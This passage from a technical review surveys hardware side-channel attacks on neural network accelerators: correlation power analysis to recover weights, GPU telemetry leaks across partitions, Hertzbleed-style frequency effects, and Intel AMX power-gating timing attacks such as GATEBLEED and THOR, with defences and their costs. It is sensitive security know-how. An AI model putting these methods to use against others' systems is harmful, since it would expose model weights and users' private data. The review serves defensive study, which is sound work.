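Islam and colleagues say that the voltage needs to be calibrated for each device and should adapt to temperature. An attacker who could heat or cool the device might therefore change its error rate. Transistors also slow with age, so a voltage that works on a new chip could cause too many errors later. Majumdar and colleagues assume that a chip's error pattern changes little over time, but none of the four studies tested aged chips.

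The defence also conflicts with protections against fault attacks. A hardware limit that accepts only safe pairs of voltage and frequency would block the undervolting that the defence needs. Letting software choose an unsafe voltage would let an attacker who controls that software do the same. Timing monitors would raise alarms during normal operation, and circuits that correct timing errors would remove the noise the defence relies on.

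Moitra and Panda showed in simulation that an attacker could exploit the same memory errors. They applied the errors to a small part of the stored weights, chosen so that over 99% of the changes went in a harmful direction. This reduced accuracy by more than 60%. The attack required complete knowledge of the network and control over where the errors occurred.

Training at low voltage avoids most of this conflict because the finished network runs at normal voltage. The training machine still has less voltage margin, though, and a malicious voltage change during training could corrupt the model. *Faults That Fortify* does not cover fault attacks.

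Designers who want noise during inference could add it at normal voltage instead of undervolting. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* suggests building noise sources into other accelerators, with a small loss of accuracy. This would give up the power saving but keep the voltage margin. An attacker could still average over the noise.

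## What power, frequency and telemetry readings reveal

Even when a chip has enough voltage margin to avoid errors, its power use depends on what it is computing. An attacker can measure that power with a probe or an on-chip sensor, infer it from changes in clock speed, or read it from the chip's own telemetry. These methods capture very different amounts of detail. The laboratory probe in one recent attack took 105 million samples per second, while the telemetry in another provided 50 per second.

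### Why power depends on data

Wires and registers use dynamic power only when they change value. Suppose an 8-bit register holds 13 (00001101). If the next value is 12 (00001100), one bit changes. If it is −14 (11110010), all eight bits change, which uses about eight times as much switching energy. Both updates take one clock cycle, so with a fixed schedule the difference appears in power measurements but not in timing.

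*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that compress earlier conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers, called the recurrent state, and reuse it for later requests. In the test, an FPGA multiplied parts of this state by the same coefficients, in the same order and number of cycles, for every person. The states came from invented conversations, each containing one of four private conditions and one of four secret words.

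A classifier using only the power traces identified the condition for 49 of 64 new people and the word for 42. When the FPGA processed public data instead, the figures were 18 and 15, close to the 16 expected from guessing. The private facts leaked even though the set-up removed all timing differences. However, the set-up favoured the attacker, because the FPGA used a single multiplier at only 10 MHz and the researchers averaged many repetitions.

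### Trace shapes and correlation

A power trace is a series of power readings over time. Its shape often shows where a network's layers begin and end, as the sensor readings in DeepStrike did. Lee and colleagues call reading a trace this way simple power analysis. The attacker doesn't have to control the inputs, and can tolerate some uncertainty because common network designs narrow the choices.

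Recovering weights usually requires correlation power analysis, which works only if the attacker knows the architecture and the inputs. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts how many bits it would change for each input, and checks whether the measured power rises and falls with the prediction.

For example, suppose a chip multiplies a known input by a secret weight, either 3 or 5. It writes the product to a register it has just reset to zero, so the number of bits that change equals the number of 1s in the product. The power readings below are invented, in arbitrary units, for a chip whose weight is 3.

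| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | Bit changes | Product if the weight is 5 | Bit changes | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (11) | 2 | 5 (101) | 2 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 9 (1001) | 2 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 27 (11011) | 4 | 45 (101101) | 4 | 7.0 |
| 13 | 39 (100111) | 4 | 65 (1000001) | 2 | 7.1 |

The correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no linear relationship. Here it is 0.99 for a weight of 3 and −0.09 for a weight of 5, so the attacker chooses 3.

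A weight of 6 would fit equally well, because doubling a binary number shifts its 1s to the left without changing how many there are. The attacker can often tell such weights apart later in the sum. If the running total is already 1 and the input is 1, a weight of 3 gives a new total of 4 (100 in binary), while a weight of 6 gives 7 (111). Attackers therefore work through a neuron's weights in order, using the ones they have found to predict each new total.

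Recovering weights from traces works well on a processor that does one multiplication at a time. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) attacked a small unprotected network on an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller and recovered 34 of the 35 weights analysed, with at most 50,000 traces. The attack assumed that the earlier weights in each neuron were already known, so an error in one weight could not affect the recovery of later ones.

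Parallel hardware makes the signal much weaker. If all 16,384 elements of the array described earlier vary independently and equally, the correlation with any single element is at most 1/√16,384, or 1/128. Chance correlations shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of traces. An attacker would therefore need about 262,000 traces for the signal to be four times the chance level, even with perfect measuring equipment.

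Lee and colleagues describe an attempted attack on a commercial edge accelerator whose internal design was unknown, which did not fully succeed even on very simple networks. An antenna near the chip can do better than a probe on the supply line because it picks up signals from some parts of the chip more strongly than others. Mohammadi and colleagues report that the BarraCUDA attack recovered the weights of convolutional layers from an NVIDIA GPU's electromagnetic emissions.

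Attackers can also record traces of known computations on an identical device they own and train a classifier on them. This takes more work beforehand but requires fewer traces from the victim's device.

### Sensors inside an FPGA

A co-tenant on an FPGA can use a delay sensor like the one in DeepStrike instead of a physical probe. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) used one to determine how a neural network was implemented on the chip.

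The victim was a dataflow accelerator, which runs all its layers at once, each on a different input. AMD's FINN tool generated it for a PYNQ-Z2 board. The attacker wanted to know how many bits each value used and how many units worked in parallel on each layer, a setting called folding. Both help with later attacks on the weights, since they determine which calculations overlap and what numbers the attacker has to predict.

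The researchers built eight versions of a five-layer digit recogniser, combining four levels of parallelism with 4-bit or 6-bit values. They recorded 800 traces of each. More parallelism made a pattern in the trace repeat faster, but single traces were too noisy to see this. The attack reduced each trace of about 129,000 samples to a few dozen numbers that captured most of the variation, then passed these to simple classifiers.

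The best classifier was over 95% accurate with one trace and almost always right after averaging four traces. The calculations took less than a second, while an earlier method took nearly two minutes per trace. The accelerator processed different, unknown inputs during the recordings, and the board's processor was running Linux, which added noise.

However, the attacker already knew the network, the software that generated the accelerator and all eight possible versions. Every layer also used the same settings. A real design could give each layer its own, which would multiply the number of possible versions.

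Power traces from an FPGA can reveal inputs too. The first layer works directly on pixels, so a large difference between neighbouring pixels causes a large change in power. Lee and colleagues explain that these changes expose the outline of an image, but mainly for simple pictures on a plain background. More recent work trains a second network to turn traces into pictures or sound. In *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, Meyers reports recognition accuracy of up to 96% for images and audio reconstructed from a single trace.

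Meyers also describes how a malicious supplier could train a network to leak its output through its power use. Such training strengthened the link between the two and improved recovery of the output by up to 33%.

### Membership inference from power

Membership inference means working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. It usually relies on the model being more confident about examples it was trained on. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) looked for signs of that confidence in power traces in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*.

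They used two microcontrollers, a 32-bit Arm chip and a simpler 8-bit one, not neural accelerators. The attacker has physical access, can submit the example in question, and knows its correct class and the model's architecture, but sees no output from the model. The attack works as follows:

1. Collect separate data similar to the victim's training data and train four substitute models on part of it.
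2. Run these models on an identical microcontroller and record traces for examples that were and were not used to train them.
3. Train a classifier to separate the two groups of traces.
4. Record the victim's power five times while it processes the example, average the traces and give the result to the classifier.

The table shows results for fully connected networks on the Arm chip, each trained on 2,000 images. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and CINIC-10 is a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10. AUC is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a random training example than to a random new one, so guessing gives 0.5.

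| Data | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | AUC from power | AUC from the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 92.2% | 0.619 | 0.658 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.9% | 83.2% | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 25.5% | 0.796 | 0.879 |
| CINIC-10 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 0.907 | 0.945 |

Hiding the model's output therefore gave little protection. But the highest result comes from a network that had mostly memorised its training images. It classified about 94% of the CINIC-10 training images correctly but only 19% of the new ones, so someone who knew only whether each answer was correct could reach an AUC of about 0.87. When Sanjaya and Mishra used only correctly classified images, the AUC from power readings fell from 0.907 to 0.685.

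Training on more images reduced the leak. The AUC for MNIST fell from 0.794 with 200 training images to 0.568 with 5,000. Many of the results were also weak when few false positives were allowed. With false positives limited to 1%, the attack identified 19.7% of the CINIC-10 training images but only 1.4% of those from MNIST.

The strongest signal came near the end of inference, when the microcontroller compared the class scores to find the highest. Traces of that step alone gave an AUC of 0.873 on CINIC-10. An accelerator that compares the scores one after another might leak similarly, since that step has little parallel activity to hide it, but the experiments did not test this.

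### When a power limit changes the clock

An attacker who can time a computation but cannot measure its power may still learn about the data if the processor is running at its power limit. Processing data that changes more bits uses more power, so the power manager lowers the clock and voltage, and the computation takes longer.

Suppose processing one set of data would use 2% more power than processing another at the same clock rate. If voltage falls in proportion to the clock rate, power varies with the cube of the clock rate, so the clock has to slow by about 0.7% to keep power the same. A 10-second computation then takes about 66 milliseconds longer, even though the number of cycles is unchanged.

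Hertzbleed, which Yingchen Wang, Riccardo Paccagnella and colleagues published in 2022, used this effect on Intel and AMD processors. They recovered secret keys from SIKE, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, by timing a server's responses over a network. The SIKE software used the same number of cycles whatever the key, which programmers had considered enough to prevent timing attacks.

The group extended the attack to integrated graphics in 2023. A graphics unit built into a processor shares a power budget with the processor's cores, so its work can change their clock rate. A malicious web page could apply a graphics filter to another site's content, measure how long the filter took and infer the colours of individual pixels.

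Neither study attacked a neural network. An NPU or integrated GPU that shares a power budget with a processor could leak in the same way, but only when the workload is heavy enough to reach the power limit. Each timing measurement covers a whole computation, so this method seems better suited to distinguishing models or broad types of input than to recovering individual weights.

### Telemetry open to ordinary software

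Telemetry lets software read power directly, without a probe. PLATYPUS (2020) used readings that Intel processors made available to unprivileged programs. As Fu and colleagues explain, it recovered AES keys by fitting many encryptions into each reading. The repetition is necessary because each reading covers far too many clock cycles to show a single operation. At 3 GHz, a reading every millisecond covers 3 million cycles.

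DeepTheft, first released in 2023, recovered network architectures as deep as ResNet-152 from Intel's power readings at about 1,000 samples per second. That rate can reveal an architecture because a large layer can run for several milliseconds. The networks ran on ordinary processors, not on dedicated accelerators. The researchers got similar results from the processor's clock rate, which ordinary users could often read even where access to the power readings was restricted.

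*Energon* (2025), by Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, studies GPUs, which run most large transformers. Its attacker reads the GPU's power and temperature through NVIDIA's management library, NVML. According to Fu and colleagues, these readings require no administrator rights and reveal a transformer's family and settings such as its size. The same paper says NVIDIA responded by recommending that operators disable telemetry on partitioned GPUs and in confidential computing.

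NVIDIA's multi-instance GPU (MIG) feature partitions a GPU so that each user has separate compute units and memory, but NVIDIA's management library, NVML, can still report the power of the whole GPU. Fu and colleagues used that reading on an A100, a data-centre GPU, to estimate a user's age while the victim's model ran inside a partition.

The attack targeted Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, a mixture-of-experts language model with a recurrent state. Each layer runs only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, for each piece of text. The private history held in the state influences which experts run, even when the new text is public and identical for everyone.

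To reveal those choices, the researchers ran the victim's session in a batch with 15 copies of a known reference session. If the victim's session needed experts the reference session did not, the GPU had extra work and finished later. The attacker read the whole-GPU power every 20 milliseconds and looked for the moment it dropped. In a preliminary test with 32 repetitions, the average delay was about 1.1 seconds. The researchers then fed delays measured against four different reference sessions into a program trained to predict age.

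The victims' histories came from a published set of comments by synthetic authors. The table shows the average error for 60 authors who were not in the age predictor's training data.

| Method | Average error in age |
|---|---|
| Always guess the median age of the training authors | 11.33 years |
| Power readings, with only the recurrent state taken from the private history | 7.78 years |
| Power readings, with the complete private session | 9.64 years |

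The first power experiment used a separate account to observe the GPU and isolated the recurrent state as the cause. The second was closer to a real attack because a single unprivileged account both sent the public requests and read the power. It beat guessing by only 1.7 years.

The attacker also needed an unusual service that let them repeatedly add text to the victim's session, though not see the replies, and that ran this session beside reference sessions they knew. Measuring one person took 320 seconds, not counting calibration. The experiment therefore shows that private information can leak across a partition boundary through power, but not that a typical cloud customer could learn a neighbour's age.

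The power reading was much easier to get. In a separate test on the same machine, an ordinary program in a container with its own small partition could read the whole GPU's power draw. Other readings are shared too. Fu and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Veiled Pathways, that used NVML's figures for traffic between the GPU and the host to identify the language model in another partition.

### How hardware and sampling speed limit each attack

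The obstacles differ with the attacker's target. The table covers dedicated accelerators and GPUs, where much of the evidence is still thin.

| Target | Effect of parallel hardware | Effect of slow telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Limited, because whole layers still change the total power | Short layers blur together, but long ones remain visible |
| Weights | Severe, because each multiplication contributes so little | Probably rules out single weights, unless the chip can be made to repeat one operation many times |
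| Inputs | Blurs fine detail, though small FPGA designs have leaked simple images and audio | Leaves broad attributes, which may take many repetitions to detect |
| Membership | Unknown for the probe attack, which used only microcontrollers | Likely to hide the brief final steps that leak most |

When the amount of computation varies with the input, slow readings may still reveal whether an example was in the training data. Sanjaya and Mishra describe an attack on mobile software that runs only part of a neural network for some inputs, either by stopping early or by skipping sections. An ordinary Android app could detect differences in energy use between training examples and new ones. The attacker first had to add specially made examples to the training data.

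### Masking and shuffling

Masking stops an attacker from predicting the numbers inside the chip. The chip splits each value into random parts, called shares, and computes on them separately. Suppose the input is 9, the weight is 3 and the chip works modulo 256, so 256 wraps to 0. The chip picks a random share, say 200, and computes the other as 65, because 200 + 65 = 265, which wraps to 9. Multiplying each share by 3 gives 600, which wraps to 88, and 195. These add up to 283, which wraps to 27, the correct product.

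The chip picks new random numbers for every inference. The attacker knows that the input is 9 but not how it was split, so they can't predict the bit changes for either share. An attacker who combines measurements of both shares may still learn something, and stopping that requires more shares.

Masking with two shares requires every multiplication to be done twice. In the earlier example of a small layer processing 256 inputs, doubling the arithmetic alone would raise total energy use by 63%, not counting the energy needed for random numbers and extra data. Functions such as ReLU also need special circuits, because neither share shows whether the complete value is negative. Casalino and colleagues describe the overhead as quadratic, so each additional share adds more than the last.

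Shuffling randomizes the order of operations instead. If a neuron processes 128 inputs in random order, a given multiplication happens at a given moment in only one trace out of 128. The correlation at that moment falls by a factor of 128, and the number of traces needed rises by a factor of about 128², or 16,384. An attacker who adds up the power over the whole neuron can reduce that increase to a factor of about 128.

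Shuffling avoids the duplicated arithmetic, but the chip has to generate random orders and fetch data in those orders. That suits a microcontroller better than a systolic array, whose efficiency depends on data moving in a fixed pattern. An array could more easily shuffle whole blocks of a layer, but that would give fewer possible orders.

Casalino and colleagues list other ways to hide the signal, such as varying the clock of the arithmetic units or using paired wires so that each cycle draws the same power whatever the data. Meyers reports that training a network to leak less made attempts to reconstruct its inputs about 66% less successful.

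Masking and shuffling do little to hide the architecture. A large layer still runs longer than a small one, so the slow changes that DeepTheft and *Energon* rely on would remain. Neither defense would have hidden the extra experts in the A100 experiment.

### Double Strike and random skipping

Ding and colleagues proposed MACPruning in 2025 as a protection with less overhead than masking. It randomly skips some of the less important pixels in a network's first layer but always processes the important ones, which limits the loss of accuracy. The skips shift later operations in time and change the running totals, so an attacker cannot easily line up the traces or predict the values. In theory, the number of traces an attacker needs grows exponentially.

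*Double Strike* broke this protection by finding the skips in the traces. The program first checks whether a pixel is important and, if it isn't, whether to skip it. On the Cortex-M4, each of the three possible outcomes leaves a power pattern with its own length and shape. The attack compares every trace with these patterns, removes skipped pixels from its predictions, and joins the parts of the trace that belong to important pixels. The traces then line up again, and ordinary correlation analysis works.

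Casalino and colleagues tested this on a network whose first layer had five neurons, with half of the less important operations skipped at random. Using up to 50,000 traces in every test, they recovered only 3 of the 25 important weights they targeted with standard correlation analysis, so MACPruning protected against an attacker who ignored the skip patterns. When they found the skips first, they recovered 24. The remaining weight was also the only one they had failed to recover from the unprotected network.

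The attack also recovered all ten of the less important weights it targeted, which the researchers had not expected. On this processor, information about one multiplication can leak during the next, so the less important weights leaked during the important operations that followed them. Effects like this can undermine other software protections if the processor combines values that the programmer meant to keep apart.

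The original MACPruning code was not public, so Casalino and colleagues attacked their own version of it. They argue that removing the branches would not fix the weakness. Important pixels are never skipped, so an attacker who can tell a skipped operation from a completed one only has to find the positions that are always completed. If the chip skips each less important pixel half the time, the chance that a given one is never skipped in 20 inferences is about one in a million.

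The paper did not test that version of the attack. It should be harder on parallel hardware, where many operations overlap and a single skip may not change the timing. But the random skips would still follow a rule that reveals which weights matter.

### Restricting telemetry and fixing the clock

Removing unprivileged access to telemetry takes much less work than redesigning the arithmetic. Linux restricted access to Intel's power readings after PLATYPUS, and an operator who follows NVIDIA's recommendation can do the same for a partitioned GPU. Customers can then no longer measure their own energy use, but the operator can keep the readings for billing and fault detection.

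Restrictions on telemetry access must cover every reading that carries the signal, including clock rate, temperature and traffic. DeepTheft succeeded with clock rates, which shows that an attacker can switch from one reading to another. The restrictions must also be in force on the machine being protected. Fu and colleagues could still read whole-GPU power from an ordinary account more than a year after *Energon* appeared. No telemetry setting stops a physical probe, a sensor on a shared FPGA or an administrator who controls the host.

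Coarser telemetry is only a partial defence. Averaging power over a second would hide most individual layers from an attack like DeepTheft. It might do less against the A100 attack, because the delay was itself about a second and the attacker could lengthen it with more repetitions. If random noise were added to the readings, an attacker could average it out, as with the undervolting defences.

Fixing the clock prevents the frequency changes behind Hertzbleed if the clock is slow enough that the chip never reaches its power limit. A clock 10% slower makes a computation take about 11% longer. Power still varies with the data at a fixed clock, and a steady clock can make power traces easier to line up. Extra work still takes extra time, so fixing the clock would not have hidden the delays in the A100 experiment.

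Fu and colleagues recommend protecting the recurrent state, which can hold private information between requests, as carefully as the conversation that produced it, and clearing or recomputing it between sessions. A cleared state cannot influence later power use, but the model forgets the earlier conversation unless the service processes it again, which produces another power trace.

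## Power gating as a timing side channel

Restricting telemetry and fixing the clock do not remove the delay while an idle unit powers back up, which an attacker can measure by timing one instruction in their own program. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) used this delay to work out which parts of a neural network had run on a server processor, and from that whether an example was in the training data.

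The attack infers from a slow instruction that the matrix unit was idle, which suggests that the network stopped early. Stopping early means that the network's confidence was high, and confidence tends to be higher on examples the network was trained on. The measurements support the early inferences well, but how well the last one holds depends heavily on the network.

### Five power states

AMX (Advanced Matrix Extensions) is a matrix unit in the cores of Intel's Xeon server processors from the fourth generation on. It can perform up to 1,024 multiply-accumulate operations on 8-bit integers per clock cycle. When idle, it powers down in stages that Kalyanapu and colleagues describe as undocumented. They found the stages by timing a single multiplication after idle periods of different lengths. The approximate times below come from their conference slides, *GateBleed* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and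 colleagues, 2025).

| State of AMX | Delay of the next multiplication | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 50 cycles | 0.025 microseconds |
| Cold 1 | 600 cycles | 0.3 microseconds |
| Cold 2 | 6,000 cycles | 3 microseconds |
| Cold 3 | 9,000 cycles | 5 microseconds |
| Cold 4 | 20,000 cycles | 10 microseconds |

One multiplication returns the unit to the warm state, so the attacker's own measurement erases the evidence. The unit must sit idle again before another measurement can be slow.

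All five states remained when the researchers fixed the clock, changed the processor's power limit or switched operating systems, which is evidence against other causes of the delays, such as the frequency changes behind Hertzbleed. The states also appeared with instructions that do not access the cache. One of the processor's sleep settings kept AMX out of its coldest state, but still left a delay of 9,000 cycles. The processor's power draw fell in steps from 142.1 watts to 138.5 as AMX moved into colder states, which is good evidence for staged power gating. Intel confirmed the findings.

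### Early exits, experts and padding

AMX timing reveals something about an input only if the input affects how the network uses AMX. Most networks run every layer for every input, but some do less work on easy inputs. An early-exit network has an extra classifier partway through. If that classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold, the network returns the classifier's answer and skips the remaining layers.

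In the mixture-of-experts models described earlier, the choice of expert also changes how long AMX stays busy, provided the experts differ in size.

An attacker could detect an early exit by timing the whole inference. A developer can prevent this by padding the short path with dummy instructions until both paths take equally long. But ordinary dummy instructions don't use AMX, so the unit powers down while they run.

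Suppose a padded network has 24 layers, each taking 2 milliseconds, and can exit after layer 12.

| Time | Input that exits early | Input that uses every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 24 ms | Layers 1 to 12 use AMX | Layers 1 to 12 use AMX |
| 24 to 48 ms | Dummy instructions run and AMX powers down | Layers 13 to 24 use AMX |
| 48 ms | The network returns its answer | The network returns its answer |
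| Just afterwards | The attacker's multiplication takes about 20,000 cycles | The attacker's multiplication takes about 50 cycles |

Padding makes both inferences take 48 milliseconds, but it also makes the attacker's measurement differ between them, so the attacker can still tell them apart. Without padding, AMX would have finished work just before the measurement in both cases, and the measurement would be fast either way.

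The idle periods in the experiments were probably shorter than in this example. After inference on a small test network, the attacker's multiplication took over 4,000 cycles longer for one group of inputs than for the other, well short of the full 20,000. One diagram in the follow-up article, *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, 2026), shows AMX staying warm after an early exit, but the article's detailed timeline agrees with the one above.

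### Sharing a core

In the local attack, the attacker's program must run on the same processor core as the neural network. The operating system switches the core between the two programs, and the attacker times an AMX instruction when their program is running. The program needs no administrator rights, shared memory, power readings or output from the model. In the membership attack, the attacker also submits the input being tested, so they know roughly when to measure.

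The delay is visible across virtual machines and even when AMX runs inside an SGX enclave. But a cloud provider would block the local attack by never letting two customers share a core. Another program using AMX on the same core would also disturb the measurements.

A remote attacker could time the service's responses instead. In a test on a Transformer, total inference time differed by about 500,000 cycles, or roughly a quarter of a millisecond, between training examples and new ones. Kalyanapu and colleagues attribute this to wake-up delays adding up across the network. But a single wake-up adds at most 20,000 cycles, so much of the difference may come from the layers that an early exit skips, and padding would remove that part.

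### Detecting exits and experts

The researchers tested the attack on a server with an Intel Xeon Gold 5420+ processor. The convolutional neural network (CNN) had six layers, recognised MNIST digits and could exit after its second layer. The early-exit Transformer had 24 layers and could exit after layer 12. The mixture-of-experts model had one expert with 24 layers and another with 10 to 22.

In the table, a true positive is an early exit, expert choice or training example that the attack identified correctly. A true negative is the opposite case, also identified correctly.

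| What the attacker inferred | Accuracy | True positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early exit in the CNN | 99.72% | 99.99% | 99.46% |
| Early exit in the Transformer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Choice of expert, depths 8 or more layers apart | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Choice of expert, 5 layers apart | 90% | 86% | 94% |
| Choice of expert, 3 layers apart | 69% | 62% | 75% |
| Choice of expert, 2 layers apart | 46% | 40% | 52% |
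| Training membership, early-exit Transformer | 81% | 78% | 84% |

The early-exit figures for the CNN cover 20,000 trials. The attack worked less well when an exit skipped fewer layers, with an AUC of 1.0 for four skipped layers and 0.85 for two.

The detailed results of the 2025 paper give a precision of 1.0 for identifying the chosen expert and 0.89 for training membership. The paper's abstract instead gives 100% accuracy and a precision of 0.89 for identifying the expert. These two figures are inconsistent, because precision is the share of positive answers that are correct, and an attack that is always right has a precision of 1. The version of the abstract in NC State's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* (2025) gives the 0.89 for membership, as the detailed results do.

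The attack identified the chosen expert perfectly only when the experts had very different depths. When their depths differed by two layers, it did no better than guessing. Many mixture-of-experts models, including Mixtral, use experts of equal size, so this attack would have little timing difference to measure. The A100 power attack described earlier did not need experts of different sizes.

Kalyanapu and colleagues also searched widely used software such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and Hugging Face's libraries, and found more than a dozen places where a private decision affects whether a matrix multiplication runs. In one, the software skips a calculation if it has stored the result for the same text, so AMX timing might reveal that someone had sent that text before. The researchers built working attacks for only some of these cases, and the 2026 follow-up describes such code as necessary but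 not sufficient for a leak.

### From an early exit to the training data

Detecting an exit tells the attacker that the network was confident. To infer membership, the attacker also needs training examples to exit early more often than new ones. If the attacker answers "member" after every early exit, detects exits perfectly and tests equal numbers of members and non-members, then

accuracy = ½ · [1 + P(exit | member) − P(exit | non-member)]

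The attack on the Transformer detected every exit correctly, so its membership results suggest that about 78% of the training sentences exited early, compared with 16% of the new ones. These rates give the reported accuracy of ½ × (1 + 0.78 − 0.16) = 0.81. The errors came from the model's behaviour, not the timing measurement.

A small experiment can more easily produce a gap that large. The training set had 784 English sentences, while the Transformer's published dimensions imply about 9.4 million weights in its 24 layers. That is roughly 12,000 weights per sentence, so the network could easily memorise its training data. The 2026 follow-up labels the result "Billion-param LLM", which does not match those dimensions.

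The follow-up also attributes the 81% to the mixture-of-experts model, not the early-exit Transformer. It says the researchers deliberately arranged for training examples to go mostly to the smaller expert, and it calls the results upper bounds. If they obtained the 81% this way, the experiment shows that AMX timing can carry membership information, but not that ordinary training would link membership to routing so strongly.

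A model that performs almost as well on new data as on its training data would leak much less. If 95% of training examples and 93% of new ones exited early, an attacker who could see every exit perfectly would distinguish the two groups with only 51% accuracy.

This also makes the 99% attack accuracy reported for the CNN hard to accept. Both *GATEBLEED* papers mention the figure, and the follow-up describes it as membership inference. Membership inference could be that accurate only if nearly every training digit exited early and nearly every new digit continued. But MNIST is an easy task, and networks are usually confident about new digits too. The microcontroller experiments described earlier found only a weak membership signal on MNIST, even in the model's probabilities. The 2025 paper's detailed results for the CNN cover only exit detection, so the 99% may refer to that instead.

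The precision of 0.89 also depends on the proportion of tested examples that were members, which the reported error rates imply was about 62%. Someone checking whether a company used their records might face a very different proportion. If one candidate record in 100 were in the training data, the attack would flag about 17 records per 100, and only about 5% of the flagged records would be members.

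A network that does the same calculations for every input does not have this leak, even if it has memorised its training data. This includes ordinary CNNs and Transformers without early exits or experts, at least for inputs of the same length. Such models may still reveal membership through their outputs or power use.

### Thor and the position of zeros

*THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, describes a different AMX leak, in which running time depends on how many of the multiplied values are zero. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles when none of the values were zero, 45,953 when half were and 38,747 when all were. The researchers suggest that AMX skips some of the work for zeros.

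The attacker tries to find which of a network's weights are zero, known as its sparsity pattern. They send an input with a random arrangement of zeros and non-zero values, then send another with the zero and non-zero positions swapped, and compare the response times. Suppose four weights are 3, 0, 5 and 0. The input (1, 0, 1, 0) produces two non-zero products, while (0, 1, 0, 1) produces none, so the first should take longer. After many random inputs, the positions that tend to be non-zero in the slower input are those with non-zero weights.

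On a single-layer network, the attack correctly classified 60% of 64 weights as zero or nonzero after 5 minutes, and all of them after 50 minutes. It does not reveal the values of the nonzero weights. A deeper network would probably be harder to attack, because the attacker chooses only the inputs to the first layer and the other layers add their own variation in timing.

The attacker and the network can run on different cores, since the attacker times the network's responses rather than their own AMX instruction. But both leaks depend on power gating. Dizani and colleagues could clearly measure the effect of zeros only when AMX was cold, so keeping the unit warm should protect against both.

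### Reading memory over a network

AMX's wake-up delay can also leak secrets unrelated to neural networks. *Exploiting Intel AMX Power Gating* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier letter from the same group, combines the delay with Spectre, a weakness that arises because processors run some instructions before checking whether they should. Such an instruction wakes AMX only if a secret bit in the server's memory has a particular value. If AMX is awake, the server answers the next request slightly sooner, and the attacker can measure the difference over the network.

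The attack leaked about one bit every 15 seconds on a busy university network. It works only if the server's software already contains suitable code, and the researchers knew of no such code in real programs. The letter reports a leakage rate 350 times that of NetSpectre, an older attack, while *GATEBLEED* reports 70,000 times. Both give the same rate for the new attack, so the discrepancy comes from their figures for NetSpectre.

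### The firmware update

The researchers reported their findings to Intel in stages between May 2023 and May 2024. In June 2024, Lenovo released firmware version 3.20 for the server the researchers had used. The 2025 *GATEBLEED* paper calls it a mitigation, but according to the letter it "inadvertently" blocks the most serious variants, so Lenovo may have written it for another purpose.

According to the conference slides, the update removes the two coldest states, as does Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.5. This stops the Spectre attack over a network, because ordinary network delays hide the shorter wake-up times. The remaining delays reach about 6,000 cycles, which is enough for the local attacks on neural networks. Thor also continued to work after the update.

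Samira Mirbagher Ajorpaz, who led the research, told NC State that an effective fix requires new hardware and would take years to reach users. She also described the work as a proof of concept. One co-author worked at Intel, and Intel Labs helped fund the research.

### The cost of hiding the power state

A microcode update could keep AMX in one state so that its delay no longer depends on recent use. Alternatively, the operating system could power AMX off whenever a core switches between programs, so that an attacker would always find it off, whatever the previous program had done. The table shows the overheads Kalyanapu and colleagues measured.

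| Protection | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Always warm | 12% | None |
| Always in the first cold state | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Always in the second cold state | 5% | 11.1% |
| Always in the coldest state | None | 35% |
| Off at each program switch, under 10 switches per second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Off at each program switch, about 1,000 per second | 11.6% | 30% |

The researchers consider switching AMX off between programs the most practical option. This uses 2% to 12% more power, depending on how often the core switches programs. It doesn't protect against an attacker who only times responses over a network, because that attack doesn't require the core to switch programs.

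Some of these overheads would probably differ for a busy neural network. A multiplication takes about 400 times as long in the coldest state as in the warm state. If that slowed the test program by only 35%, AMX multiplications must originally have taken less than 0.1% of its running time. A network that uses AMX constantly would become far slower, so locking the unit in its coldest state isn't realistic for serving models.

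Wake-up delays also account for only a small part of the 30% slowdown. A thousand 10-microsecond wake-ups per second take 10 milliseconds, or about 1% of the time. The test must have included some other overhead, and a more efficient implementation might avoid part of it.

Developers can also change the model's software. Dummy instructions that use AMX would keep the unit warm after an early exit, but they would use some of the energy the exit was meant to save. A mixture-of-experts model could run every expert and discard the results it doesn't need. If it normally uses 2 of 16 experts, running all of them could take up to eight times as long.

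Hiding the model's confidence scores does not help, because the attacker never uses them. Kalyanapu and colleagues also reject differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can influence a model, but they report no test of it. The follow-up argues that it protects only the model's output. That seems mistaken, because the guarantee applies to the trained weights, which the network uses to decide whether to exit. Differentially private training should therefore also make membership harder to infer from exits, usually with some loss of accuracy. It would not hide the exits themselves or the choice of expert.

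### Other accelerators

The measurements all come from one model of Xeon. Kalyanapu and colleagues report no tests on Intel's fifth- and sixth-generation Xeons, which also include AMX, or on a GPU or dedicated accelerator. They call it an open question whether other accelerators built into processor cores leak in the same way.

The compiler-controlled gating that Xue and Huang propose might leak less. If each unit wakes before it is needed, a network with a fixed schedule may have no wake-up delay for an attacker to measure. An early exit or a choice between experts would make the schedule depend on the input again. An attacker would still need a way to time the unit, which is harder if the chip runs only one customer's work at a time.

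NVIDIA's IGX boards can power off a whole GPU, which gives a much coarser signal. A slow start would show that the GPU had been idle for some time, but not which network layers had run before that.

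## Recovering data left in SRAM

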